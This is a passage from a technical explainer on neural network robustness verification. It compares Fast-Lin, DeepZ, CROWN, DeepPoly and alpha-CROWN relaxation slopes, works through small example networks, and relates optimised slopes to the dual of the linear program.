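Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in April 2018, was the earliest of these methods. It makes the lower line parallel to the chord, with slope u/(u − l), and they say they chose these lines for efficiency. Since both lines have the same slope, D⁽ᵏ⁾ no longer depends on the signs of the coefficients, so the upper and lower bounds share one matrix A⁽⁰⁾ and differ only in their constants. Fast-Lin can also save each product of a weight matrix and a slope matrix and reuse it when bounding the next layer.

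Wong and Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from the dual of a linear program. Weng and colleagues call the agreement a coincidence, since the two derivations have little in common.

DeepZ, another method from 2018, also uses parallel lines, but it works forward from the input. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, represent each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share the same symbols, and this is how DeepZ keeps track of dependencies. The resulting set of possible values is a zonotope. For a ReLU on [−2, 2], DeepZ writes

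h = z/2 + ½ + ½e

where e is a new noise symbol. As e goes from −1 to 1, h moves from the line z/2 up to the chord z/2 + 1. In the example network this gives y = 0.5x₁ + 1.1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂, which ranges from −0.4 to 2.6. Fast-Lin gives exactly the same two bounds.

The two methods also agreed in a test on a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, where DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. DeepZ's running time rose with ε, because every unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol. According to Salman and colleagues, the verifier Neurify uses the same parallel lines.

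CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced later in 2018, allows the two lines to have different slopes. Its rule picks the α that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Since the chord is fixed, this also minimises the area between the two lines. With gaps of α|l| at z = l and (1 − α)u at z = u, that area is

½(u − l)(α|l| + (1 − α)u)

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint, α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if u is smaller. If u equals |l|, every slope gives the same area, and CROWN uses 1.

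DeepPoly, published in January 2019, uses the same rule except that the slope is 0 in a tie. Salman and colleagues describe CROWN and DeepPoly as giving numerically identical bounds, which is true except when there is a tie.

DeepZ's slope also minimises an area. In a zonotope, the upper and lower lines must be parallel, so changing the slope moves both, and the parallelogram is smallest when its upper side is the chord. Its area is then |l|u, twice the triangle's. With CROWN's rule, the area exceeds the triangle's by half the square of the smaller of |l| and u. On [−1, 3], for example, the parallel lines enclose an area of 3, CROWN's lines enclose 2, and the triangle has an area of 1.5. The more lopsided the interval, the closer CROWN's region comes to the triangle.

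### The rules on the example network

Both unstable ReLUs in the example have the interval [−2, 2], so the area rule gives a tie. The table shows each method's lower bound on y.

| Method | α₁ and α₂ | Linear bound | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN (area rule, ties to 1) | 1 | 1.5x₁ + 0.1 | −1.4 |
| DeepPoly (area rule, ties to 0) | 0 | −0.5x₁ + 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Fast-Lin and DeepZ (parallel to the chord) | ½ | 0.5x₁ + 0.1 | −0.4 |
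| Interval arithmetic | none | none | −0.4 |

The true minimum is 0.1, so none of these methods proves that y is positive, and CROWN does worse than interval arithmetic.

CROWN's bound is lowest at x₁ = −1. If x₂ is 0 there, z₁ and z₂ are both −1, so both ReLUs output 0 and y is 0.6. But the lines with slope 1 put h₁ and h₂ at −1 each, which lowers the bound by 2. Interval arithmetic avoids this error because its lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative. A lower line with slope 0 stays at 0, and the chord never exceeds u, so in a network with one hidden layer, a backward pass with all lower slopes at 0 is never looser than interval arithmetic.

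CROWN's poor result here does not depend on how it breaks ties. If z₁ and z₂ each had an extra bias of 0.01, their intervals would be [−1.99, 2.01], so DeepPoly would also have to choose slope 1, and both methods would give −1.38. With a bias of −0.01, both would choose slope 0 and give −0.4. Changing each bias by 0.02 therefore changes the bound by almost 1, even though the true minimum barely moves.

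The term −0.5h₃ contributes −0.5x₁ to the bound, and the lower lines for h₁ and h₂ add (α₁ + α₂)x₁. The coefficient of x₁ is therefore 1.5 if both slopes are 1 and −0.5 if both are 0. It is zero when the slopes sum to 0.5, and alpha-CROWN finds such slopes. A rule based only on l and u cannot take the third ReLU into account, and Xu and colleagues describe such rules as heuristics. The slopes they give are still useful starting points, and Luna initialises its optimisation with those from an ordinary CROWN pass.

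### How CROWN compared with Fast-Lin in 2018

On trained networks, CROWN's rule did better than parallel lines. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on networks that Weng and colleagues had trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each of 100 test images, they picked a wrong label at random and computed each method's certified radius, the largest ε at which the method could prove that this label would not get the highest score.

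Finding that radius takes a binary search. A larger ε widens the intervals for the hidden neurons, which changes the chords and slopes, so the bound is not linear in ε even though the concretisation formula looks linear. The search therefore has to recompute every layer's bounds for each ε it tries.

The table gives the average radii for two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer. The last column gives the average size of the smallest successful change an attack found.

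| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ1 | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 17.2 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.89 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ1 | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 0.0218 |

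CROWN took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin in these tests. On the MNIST network with the ℓ∞ norm, for instance, CROWN averaged 3.6 seconds per image on a single processor thread, compared with 1.5 seconds for Fast-Lin.

The gains were smaller on shallow networks, at 8 to 10% with two layers of 1,024 neurons and about 15 to 17% with three layers. This is probably because each hidden layer's bounds determine the lines for the next, so the benefit of better slopes builds up with depth.

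Even so, the attacks needed changes 8 to 20 times as large as CROWN's certified radii. The true smallest change lies between the two, and the table alone can't show whether the attacks or the certificates were further from it. Weng and colleagues' results on tiny MNIST networks, with 20 neurons per layer, suggest that most of the gap came from the certificates. Reluplex could compute the exact ℓ∞ radius for these networks, which averaged 0.078 with two layers and 0.068 with three. The attacks came within 4% and 19% of these values, while Fast-Lin certified only 0.031 and 0.023.

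## Optimising the slopes by gradient steps

CROWN sets each slope once, from the interval of a single neuron. Alpha-CROWN starts from the same slopes, then adjusts them all together to raise the final bound.

### Why one neuron's interval is not enough

The lower line αz lies below the ReLU by (1 − α)z where the neuron is on and by α|z| where it is off. Concretisation minimises A⁽⁰⁾x + c over C, so only the error at the minimising input, the worst input x*, affects the final bound. For a neuron with a positive coefficient, a smaller slope raises the expression at x* if the neuron is off there, and a larger slope raises it if the neuron is on. But every neuron contributes to A⁽⁰⁾, so x* depends on all of them, not just on one neuron's l and u.

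The example network shows how far the best slopes can move. Give its third term a weight w between 0 and 2, and adjust the constant to match:

y = h₁ + h₂ − w·h₃ + w + 0.1

The original network has w = 0.5. The true minimum is 0.1 for every w in this range, and the backward pass gives the lower bound

0.1 − |α₁ + α₂ − w| − |α₁ − α₂|

This reaches 0.1 only when both slopes equal w/2. The best slopes therefore go from 0 to 1 as w goes from 0 to 2, although z₁, z₂ and their intervals stay the same. DeepPoly's slopes of 0 are best only at w = 0, Fast-Lin's slopes of ½ only at w = 1, and CROWN's slopes of 1 only at w = 2.

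### Earlier methods that tuned the bound

Two earlier methods also improved a bound by gradient steps. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) computed an upper bound on the largest possible violation of a property. They replaced the equations that connect each layer to the next with terms added to the objective, each a multiplier times the amount by which an equation fails. In a real run of the network, every equation holds and the added terms are zero, so the new maximum is never below the true one, whatever the multipliers are.

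This relaxed problem splits into small ones that are easy to solve exactly. For an unstable ReLU, for example, the method only needs to compare the values at l, 0 and u. It then adjusts the multipliers by subgradient steps, which are gradient steps for functions with kinks, to lower the bound. It can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) states that any multipliers that make the bound on the violation zero or negative prove the property.

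Dvijotham and colleagues' optimisation problem is convex in the multipliers, so every local optimum is global. They contrast this with Wong and Kolter's backward procedure, which is easier to combine with training but makes the optimisation non-convex. Alpha-CROWN's objective can also be non-convex.

*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) came closer to alpha-CROWN by tuning the lines themselves. For an unstable ReLU, it kept the chord and adjusted the lower slope by projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and moves any slope that falls outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest edge. It also tuned the lines for the sigmoid and tanh activation functions.

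They first proved that if every neuron's bound uses the same lines, with one line on each side, CROWN gives the best bound a linear program could find with those lines. A better bound therefore requires different lines or more of them. Their method let each neuron's bound use its own lines in the earlier layers.

The table shows the average ℓ∞ radii that the two methods certified on MNIST classifiers. The linear program used both lower edges of each triangle. Both methods ran on a CPU, and the times are per image.

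| Network | CROWN | Fastened CROWN | Linear program | Time, Fastened CROWN | Time, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 | 1.3 s | 12 s |
| 20 layers of 20 neurons | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| 5 layers of 100 neurons | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| 7 layers of 100 neurons | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | none | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

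Tuning the slopes achieved most of the linear program's improvement in much less time. The gain over CROWN was 31% on the 20-layer network and about 6 or 7% on the others. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Lyu and colleagues could not use the linear program, and they optimised neurons in groups to save time. On the ReLU networks, the ℓ∞ radii grew by 1 to 9%, but in one ℓ2 test the average radius fell by 0.6%. On sigmoid networks of the same width, the ℓ∞ radii grew by 18 to 38%.

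Lyu's method optimises each neuron's bound separately, with the intervals of earlier layers held fixed. In alpha-CROWN, Xu and colleagues used the gradient of the output bound to adjust the slopes that determine those intervals as well. They also ran the optimisation on GPUs and used it as the bounding step of a complete verifier, which has to bound many subproblems quickly.

### The optimisation problem

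Let α stand for the list of all the slopes, and write L(x, α) and U(x, α) for the linear lower and upper bounds that the backward passes produce. Alpha-CROWN's two problems are:

lower bound: max over α of [ min over x in C of L(x, α) ]

upper bound: min over α of [ max over x in C of U(x, α) ]

Each entry of α has to stay between 0 and 1. The inner step is concretisation. For a box, it gives the lower bound

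g(α) = A⁽⁰⁾x₀ + c − ε‖A⁽⁰⁾‖₁

where A⁽⁰⁾ and c depend on the slopes. The search therefore only has to cover α. If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the highest possible value of g equals the LP bound.

Equation 9 in the 2020 paper has "min" over α for the lower bound and "max" for the upper bound. This is a misprint, because these would give the loosest bounds (a lower bound of −1.4 in the example), while the surrounding text describes tightening them. Later papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by LeCates and Wu, use "max" for the lower bound.

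### The algorithm

To compute a lower bound, alpha-CROWN takes these steps:

1. Run CROWN once, and use its slopes for the unstable ReLUs as starting values.
2. Carry the linear bound back to the input with the current slopes.
3. Concretise it to get g(α).
4. If this is the best bound so far, save it. If it is positive, the property holds and the search can stop.
5. Compute the derivative of g with respect to every slope.
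6. Add to each slope its derivative times a step size.
7. Clip the slopes, replacing any value below 0 by 0 and any value above 1 by 1.
8. Go back to step 2. After a set number of steps, or when the bound stops improving, return the best bound.

For an upper bound, step 6 subtracts instead of adding, and the best bound is the lowest one.

Step 5 needs no special derivation. The backward pass consists of matrix products, additions and choices between lines, so a machine-learning library can differentiate it automatically, as it does when training a network. These libraries usually minimise a loss, so Luna uses minus the sum of the lower bounds as the loss.

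The derivative also has a simple meaning. For an unstable neuron whose coefficient a is positive, it is

a × (the value of z at the worst input x*)

In the first hidden layer, this is the neuron's actual pre-activation at x*. In later layers, it is the value of z computed from the lines chosen for the earlier layers. The step reduces the slope if this value is negative and increases it if the value is positive. The derivative thus provides the information about the other neurons that CROWN's rule lacks.

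### Three steps on the example network

In the original example, the lower bound on y is

g(α) = 0.1 − |α₁ + α₂ − 0.5| − |α₁ − α₂|

CROWN's slopes are (1, 1), which give the linear bound 1.5x₁ + 0.1. This is lowest at x₁ = −1. The coefficient of x₂ is zero, so any x₂ is equally bad, and automatic differentiation normally treats this tie as x₂ = 0. At this input z₁ and z₂ are both −1, so both derivatives are −1. With a step size of 0.25, both slopes fall by 0.25 each time:

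| Steps taken | Slopes | Linear bound | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.5x₁ + 0.1 | −1.4 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.75) | x₁ + 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5x₁ + 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The third step proves that y is always positive. It also gives the true minimum, so no sound method could do better here.

The best slopes lie strictly between 0 and 1, so trying every combination of 0 and 1 would not have found them. The combination (0, 0) gives −0.4, and the other three all give −1.4.

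### Step counts and default settings

In their 2020 experiments, Xu and colleagues took 100 gradient steps for the first bound on the whole input set. They took up to 10 steps for each subproblem created by branch and bound, stopping once the bound was positive or no longer improved. They report that computing bounds this way can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

The current defaults are in auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, part of the documentation for the Python library that computes the bounds in alpha-beta-CROWN:

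| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Starting slopes | From one CROWN pass |
| Optimiser | Adam |
| Step size for the slopes | 0.5, multiplied by 0.98 after each step |
| Result | The best bound, saved only from about halfway through the run |
| Stopping without progress | Considered after 10 steps with no improvement |
| Stopping once the bound passes a threshold | Off unless the user supplies a criterion |

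Adam is a gradient method that scales each variable's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Its first step changes every slope that has a nonzero derivative by roughly the full step size, which here is half the permitted range. On the example network, this step would move the slopes from (1, 1) to about (0.5, 0.5). The decay reduces the step size to about 0.33 after 20 steps and 0.07 after 100.

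The user sets the number of steps. LeCates and Wu used 20 steps and a step size of 0.5 when they compared Luna with auto_LiRPA in 2026.

The documentation misstates CROWN's rule for the starting slopes. It describes the rule as using slope 1 when the chord's slope is greater than one, but the chord's slope, u/(u − l), is always below one. The correct threshold is one half, because CROWN uses slope 1 when u is larger than |l|, which is exactly when u/(u − l) exceeds ½.

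### Why every step gives a sound bound

Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, and clipping keeps them in this range. Every bound the search computed for the example network is therefore valid, including the useless −1.4. If the optimiser stops early, steps in the wrong direction or gets stuck, the bound may be loose but is still sound. Wang and colleagues note that soundness doesn't depend on convergence or on a convex objective.

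The minimum over x, by contrast, has to be exact. A search that tried different inputs and stopped too soon would return a value of L(x, α) above the minimum, which might not be a lower bound on f. Alpha-CROWN therefore uses the concretisation formula for x and gradient steps only for α.

Software can therefore search for good slopes separately from proving the bounds. TorchLean's *α-CROWN configuration* describes this design for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A separate optimiser can tune the slopes before Lean replays the certificate, and Lean stores the slopes and the resulting linear bounds. TorchLean uses the same lower lines as alpha-CROWN, so an optimiser error cannot make the certificate wrong as long as the slopes stay in range.

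### Kinks

The bound g is not smooth. When a coefficient in A⁽⁰⁾ changes sign, the worst input jumps from one end of the box to the other, and the derivative jumps with it. A fixed step size can then overshoot repeatedly. On the example network, steps of 0.2 lead from (1, 1) to (0.2, 0.2), where the bound is 0, just short of proving that y is positive. The derivatives turn positive at (0.2, 0.2), so the next step returns to (0.4, 0.4), where the bound is −0.2, and the search alternates between these two points forever.

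Smaller steps solve this. From (0.2, 0.2), a step of 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0.3), and a step of 0.05 then leads to (0.25, 0.25), where the bound proves the property. Saving the best bound also helps, because the final step's bound may be worse.

At a kink, more than one derivative is valid, and some of them give no immediate improvement. At (1, 1), every x₂ gives the same lowest value, so a program could also pick x₂ = −1. Then z₁ is −2 and z₂ is 0, and a step of size 0.25 leads to (0.5, 1), where the bound is still −1.4. The next step changes only α₂ and raises the bound to −0.4 at (0.5, 0.5).

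### Several layers and zero gradients

With one hidden layer and fixed pre-activation bounds, L(x, α) is linear in the slopes α for every fixed x. The bound g is the minimum of these linear functions over x, so it is concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is global, so gradient steps with suitably shrinking sizes approach the best bound from any starting point.

With more hidden layers, the slopes of different layers multiply each other, so g need not be concave. Lyu and colleagues proved that optimising the relaxation lines is generally a non-convex problem for networks with more than two layers, counting the output layer.

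A small network shows what can go wrong. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

h = max(0, x),  v = h − 0.5,  f = max(0, v) − x/4

(An always-on neuron in each hidden layer can carry the −x/4 to the output.) Both ReLUs shown here are unstable. With slope α₁ for the ReLU on x and α₂ for the one on v, the backward pass gives

f ≥ α₂(α₁x − 0.5) − x/4 = (α₁α₂ − 0.25)x − 0.5α₂

so the lower bound is

g(α) = −|α₁α₂ − 0.25| − 0.5α₂

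The true minimum of f is −0.125, at x = 0.5, and the slopes (1, 0.25) give exactly this bound.

DeepPoly's rule sets both slopes to 0, which gives a bound of −0.25. Gradient steps from there leave both slopes unchanged. Since α₂ is 0, h has no effect on the bound, so the derivative with respect to α₁ is 0. The derivative with respect to α₂ is −0.5, so a step makes α₂ negative and clipping returns it to 0. This point is a local maximum but not the global one. The bound is not a concave function of the slopes, because halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 0.25) it is still −0.25, which is lower than the average of its values at the two ends.

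CROWN's rule happens to give a better starting point. It uses slope 1 for the ReLU on x, so the computed interval for v is [−1.5, 0.5], which leads to slope 0 for the ReLU on v. The bound at (1, 0) is again −0.25, but the derivative with respect to α₂ is 0.5. With that interval held fixed, two steps of size 0.25 raise the bound to −0.1875 and then to the exact value, −0.125. Since every starting point gives sound bounds, a verifier could try several and keep the best result.

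This network also shows why the slopes must be clipped. If α₁ could be 2, the slopes (2, 0.125) would give a "lower bound" of −0.0625, which is above the true minimum. An optimiser without clipping would tend to move towards such values because they increase the formula's value.

A slope's derivative can also be zero because its neuron has a negative coefficient. A lower bound uses the chord for such a neuron, so the slope has no effect. It can start to matter later if changes in other slopes make the coefficient positive. When Luna replaces a newly computed hidden-layer bound with a better one from an earlier step, this would normally block the gradient, so Luna passes the gradient through as if the replacement had not happened.

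### Separate slopes for each bound

Slopes that are best for one output can be poor for another. Suppose a network has two outputs, both versions of y from the start of this section, with w = 0.5 and w = 1.5. The best slopes for z₁ and z₂ are (0.25, 0.25) for one output and (0.75, 0.75) for the other. With separate slopes, both lower bounds are 0.1, so alpha-CROWN proves that both outputs are positive. No shared pair of slopes can do this. If both slopes equal t, the bounds are

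0.1 − |2t − 0.5| and 0.1 − |2t − 1.5|

and their sum is never more than −0.8. Slopes of 0.25 give 0.1 and −0.9, for example, and slopes of 0.5 give −0.4 for both. Unequal slopes only lower both bounds further.

Separate slopes also make it easy to optimise many outputs at once. The program can differentiate the sum of all the lower bounds. If the hidden-layer bounds are fixed, each slope affects only its own output's bound, so improving one bound does not worsen another.

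The lower and upper bounds on the same output can also need different slopes, but only in networks with more than one hidden layer. With a single hidden layer, a neuron's slope affects the lower bound if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper bound if it is negative, so it never affects both.

In a deeper network, the coefficient can differ between the two passes. Suppose h feeds an unstable neuron in the next layer with weight 1, and also reaches the output with weight −0.75 along another path. Suppose also that the next neuron's lower line has slope 1, its chord has slope 0.5, and its output has weight 1. The coefficient of h is then 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the lower pass and 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 in the upper pass, so both passes use the lower line for h. The worst input can differ between the passes, so one bound may improve with a larger slope and the other with a smaller one. LeCates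 and Wu report that sharing slopes between the two bounds often makes them less precise. Luna therefore optimises the slopes for each bound in a separate run, which takes more computation.

The same reasoning applies to the hidden layers, where every neuron has its own l and u. Wang and colleagues describe a separate set of slopes for each of these bounds, with one slope for every unstable ReLU in the earlier layers. With three hidden layers of 1,000 unstable ReLUs each, the bounds for the second layer would need 1,000 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 million slopes, and those for the third layer would need 4 million.

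To reduce this, Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share their slopes, which would cut the total in this example from 6 million to 6,000. In auto_LiRPA, sharing is off by default. The documentation suggests turning it on for very large models, where it saves memory but slightly loosens the bounds.

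## The slopes as dual variables of a linear program

Alpha-CROWN replaces the two lower edges of each triangle with one line, while a linear program can use both edges. With l and u fixed, the best slopes still give exactly the LP bound, because they are a compact form of the variables in the linear program's partner, called its dual.

### The linear program

A linear program minimises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Here its variables are all the numbers in the network: the inputs x, the pre-activations z and the ReLU outputs h. It minimises

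f = W⁽ᴸ⁾h⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᴸ⁾

subject to these constraints:

- Each input is within ε of its value in x₀.
- z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾ for each hidden layer k, with h⁽⁰⁾ = x.
- h = z for each ReLU that is always on, and h = 0 for each one that is always off.
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for each unstable ReLU.

The verifier computes l and u beforehand, so they are constants in the program. If they were variables, the chord would contain products and ratios of variables, and the program would not be linear.

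Every run of the network satisfies these constraints, so the program's optimum, the LP bound, is never above the true minimum of f. The bound can be below the minimum because the triangles also allow values that no run produces.

For the example network, the program minimises

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃ + 0.6

over eight variables: two inputs, three pre-activations and three ReLU outputs. As before, h₃ = x₁ + 1, and the chords of the two unstable ReLUs are z₁/2 + 1 and z₂/2 + 1.

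### Weak and strong duality

A point that satisfies all the constraints is called feasible. The optimum can't be higher than the value at any feasible point. In the example, the point x = (0, 0), h₁ = h₂ = 0, h₃ = 1 is feasible and gives y = 0.1, so the LP bound is at most 0.1.

Showing that the optimum is no lower than some number takes a different argument, which adds up constraints. Multiply h₁ ≥ 0 by 0.75 and h₁ ≥ z₁ by 0.25, and add the results:

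h₁ ≥ 0.25z₁

The same weights give h₂ ≥ 0.25z₂. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, it follows that h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.5x₁, and therefore

y ≥ 0.5x₁ − 0.5(x₁ + 1) + 0.6 = 0.1

This holds at every feasible point, so the LP bound is exactly 0.1. Slopes of (0.25, 0.25) are also the best possible, because the sum uses the lower lines 0.25z₁ and 0.25z₂.

The weights in such a sum are called multipliers. An inequality needs a multiplier of at least 0, because a negative one would reverse it. An equation can have a multiplier of either sign. Finding the multipliers that give the highest lower bound is a linear program called the dual, and the original program is called the primal.

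Weak duality means that every valid choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the primal optimum, which follows from adding up the constraints. The best multipliers give the optimum exactly, by strong duality, which holds for every linear program with a finite optimum. This program has one because any run of the network is feasible, and the input box and the triangles bound every variable.

Salman and colleagues proved strong duality for a wider class of problems, where the input set can be any convex set, such as an ℓ2 ball, and the bounds on an activation function can be curved. Slater's condition, the usual test for strong duality in such problems, requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly, and a network may have no such point. For example, if a neuron has zero weights and a bias of −1, then z is always −1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the chord is 0 at that point, so h must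 be 0 and cannot satisfy either the chord constraint or h ≥ 0 strictly. Their proof avoids the condition by showing that a small change to the constraints can lower the optimum only by a proportionally small amount.

### From the dual to the backward pass

The dual's multipliers can be worked out one layer at a time, starting from the output. Suppose the expression to bound from below contains a·h, where h is the output of an unstable ReLU. Give the constraint h ≥ 0 the multiplier μ, h ≥ z the multiplier γ, and the chord the multiplier λ. The weighted sum of the three inequalities is

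(μ + γ − λ)h ≥ γz − λu(z − l)/(u − l)

The left side must equal a·h to replace it, so μ + γ − λ = a. This gives a lower bound on a·h that depends only on z.

Using the lower edges and the chord at the same time gains nothing. Reducing λ by some amount t, and μ + γ by the same amount in their existing proportions, leaves a unchanged. It raises the right side by t times the gap between the chord and the lower line, which is never negative for z between l and u. One of the two sides of the triangle can therefore always have a multiplier of zero:

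- If a is positive, λ = 0 and μ + γ = a. The bound is a·h ≥ γz.
- If a is negative, μ = γ = 0 and λ = −a. The bound is a times the chord.
- If a is zero, all three multipliers are zero.

For a positive coefficient, define

α = γ/(μ + γ) = γ/a

The bound then becomes a·h ≥ a·αz, which is the lower line that the backward pass uses. Here α is the share of the coefficient a that goes to the edge h ≥ z, and the remaining 1 − α goes to h ≥ 0. Neither multiplier can be negative, so α must lie between 0 and 1.

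This also explains why one adjustable line can replace two edges. The linear program keeps both edges, but any single proof of a lower bound combines them in one proportion, and adjusting α covers every proportion.

The equation z = Wh + b then turns the coefficients of this layer's z into coefficients of the previous layer's h, which is the step A⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾W⁽ᵏ⁾ from the matrix recursion. At the input, the coefficient of each xᵢ is the i-th entry of A⁽⁰⁾. One of the two limits on xᵢ removes this coefficient, with a multiplier equal to its absolute value, and adds a penalty of ε times that value. The penalties sum to ε‖A⁽⁰⁾‖₁, so concretisation is the last step of the dual calculation, and the final value is g(α).

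Each rule for setting the slopes therefore gives one valid set of multipliers. The table shows these multipliers for the example network, where h₁ and h₂ both have coefficient 1.

| Slopes α₁ and α₂ | Multiplier on each h ≥ 0 | Multiplier on each h ≥ z | Multiplier on an input limit | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 on x₁ ≥ −1 | −1.4 |
| 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 on x₁ ≥ −1 | −0.4 |
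| 0 (DeepPoly) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 on x₁ ≤ 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 (best) | 0.75 | 0.25 | none | 0.1 |

### Wong and Kolter's dual network

Wong and Kolter derived this dual in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017). To train provably robust classifiers, they needed a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss over all allowed changes to a training image. The polytope in their title is the region the relaxed constraints allow, which contains every output the real network can produce.

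They showed that the dual has the form of a second network that runs from the output back to the input, as backpropagation does. This network has a free α between 0 and 1 at every unstable ReLU. Any valid multipliers give a guaranteed bound, so Wong and Kolter did not have to find the best ones. They set α to u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, and ran the backward network once.

This is also the slope that Fast-Lin uses. Salman and colleagues showed why the two methods agree, which Weng and colleagues had called a coincidence. The dual calculation reproduces Fast-Lin when it uses the chord's slope and CROWN when it uses CROWN's rule. Alpha-CROWN uses the same dual network but optimises the slopes that the earlier methods fixed.

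The papers use different symbols for the same quantities. Wong and Kolter's ν̂ for layer k is −A⁽ᵏ⁾, and their ν is −A⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁾, so the bound uses the chord where ν̂ is positive.

### When the best slopes reach the LP bound

For fixed l and u, the result is

max over α of g(α) = LP bound

Xu and colleagues stated this in 2020, based on the connection that Salman and colleagues had drawn between slopes and dual variables. Wang and colleagues proved a version in 2021 that also covers the case conditions of branch and bound, which need an extra multiplier, beta. Without case conditions, the proof has two halves:

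1. Any slopes give valid multipliers. For an unstable ReLU with a positive coefficient a, these are μ = (1 − α)a and γ = αa. By weak duality, g(α) is therefore never above the LP bound.
2. An optimal dual solution gives slopes. Setting α = γ/(μ + γ) at every neuron, or any value where both multipliers are zero, makes the backward pass return the dual optimum. By strong duality, this equals the LP bound.

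The second half means that a verifier could solve the linear program and convert its multipliers into slopes. A single backward pass with these slopes would reproduce the LP bound without a solver.

The best slopes also indicate where the linear program reaches its minimum. In an optimal solution, only constraints that hold with equality can have positive multipliers. For an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient, this leaves three cases:

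- If z is positive at the minimum, h is above 0, so the edge h ≥ 0 gets no weight and α = 1.
- If z is negative, h is above z, so the edge h ≥ z gets no weight and α = 0.
- If z is 0, both edges can hold with equality, and α can take a value in between.

The example network is in the third case, since z₁ and z₂ are both 0 at x = (0, 0).

The equality holds for one bound at a time, because each bound has its own linear program. Bounds that share slopes may not all reach their LP bounds.

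Wang and colleagues state the result for fixed l and u, but it also depends on how l and u are computed. The argument for dropping either the chord or the lower edges assumed that z stays between l and u when the pass continues into the earlier layers. This holds if l and u come from interval arithmetic or backward passes, because the relaxed earlier layers then already imply these limits. It may not hold if l and u come from a stronger method.

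For example, take h₁ and h₂ from the example network, and suppose the next layer has a neuron with pre-activation v = h₁ + h₂ − 1. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2, so an exact solver would give v the range [−1, 1]. The triangle for v then excludes values of v above 1, which constrains h₁ + h₂ to at most 2 in the linear program. If the output is −h₁ − h₂, the LP bound is −2. The backward pass never uses the triangle for v, because the ReLU on v has coefficient 0 in this output. It replaces h₁ and h₂ by their chords and gets −3 for any choice of slopes.

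This can matter in practice. For some small networks, Wang and colleagues computed some of the hidden-layer bounds with a mixed-integer solver, which can handle the on/off choice of a ReLU exactly.

Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound from Dvijotham and colleagues' earlier method equals the LP bound, even though that method puts multipliers on the exact ReLU equations instead of the triangles. Once the multipliers are fixed, the method minimises a linear function of z and h over the ReLU's graph. Minimising over the whole triangle gives the same value, because a linear function on a triangle always attains its minimum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph.

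### What gradient steps can miss

The equality holds for the best slopes, which gradient steps may not find. The dual is a linear program, so it has no false local optima, but changing from multipliers to slopes creates one at slopes (0, 0) in the previous section's two-layer network.

In that network, let γ₁ and γ₂ be the multipliers on h ≥ z for the first and second ReLU. The second ReLU has coefficient 1, so γ₂ = α₂. The first ReLU's coefficient is whatever the second one passes back, so γ₁ = α₁α₂. In terms of the multipliers, the lower bound is

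−|γ₁ − 0.25| − 0.5γ₂, with 0 ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₂ ≤ 1

This function is concave. At γ₁ = γ₂ = 0 the bound is −0.25, and raising both multipliers to 0.1 improves it to −0.2. The corresponding slopes are α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.1, so α₁ has to jump from 0 to 1, which small steps in the multipliers could achieve but small steps in the slopes can't.

Optimised slopes can still come close to the LP bound. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues ran up to 200 gradient steps, then built a new linear program with the resulting values of l and u. Its bound was only slightly tighter. Part of the difference may arise because they used the same slopes for the output bound and the hidden-layer bounds.

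The same search had already exceeded the LP bound for the original l and u, which is consistent with the theorem because the search had tightened l and u along the way. The theorem also doesn't establish how far the LP bound is from the true minimum. The two are equal in the example network because the linear program reaches its minimum at values the network actually computes for some input, but usually there is a gap.

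### Interrupted searches and GPUs

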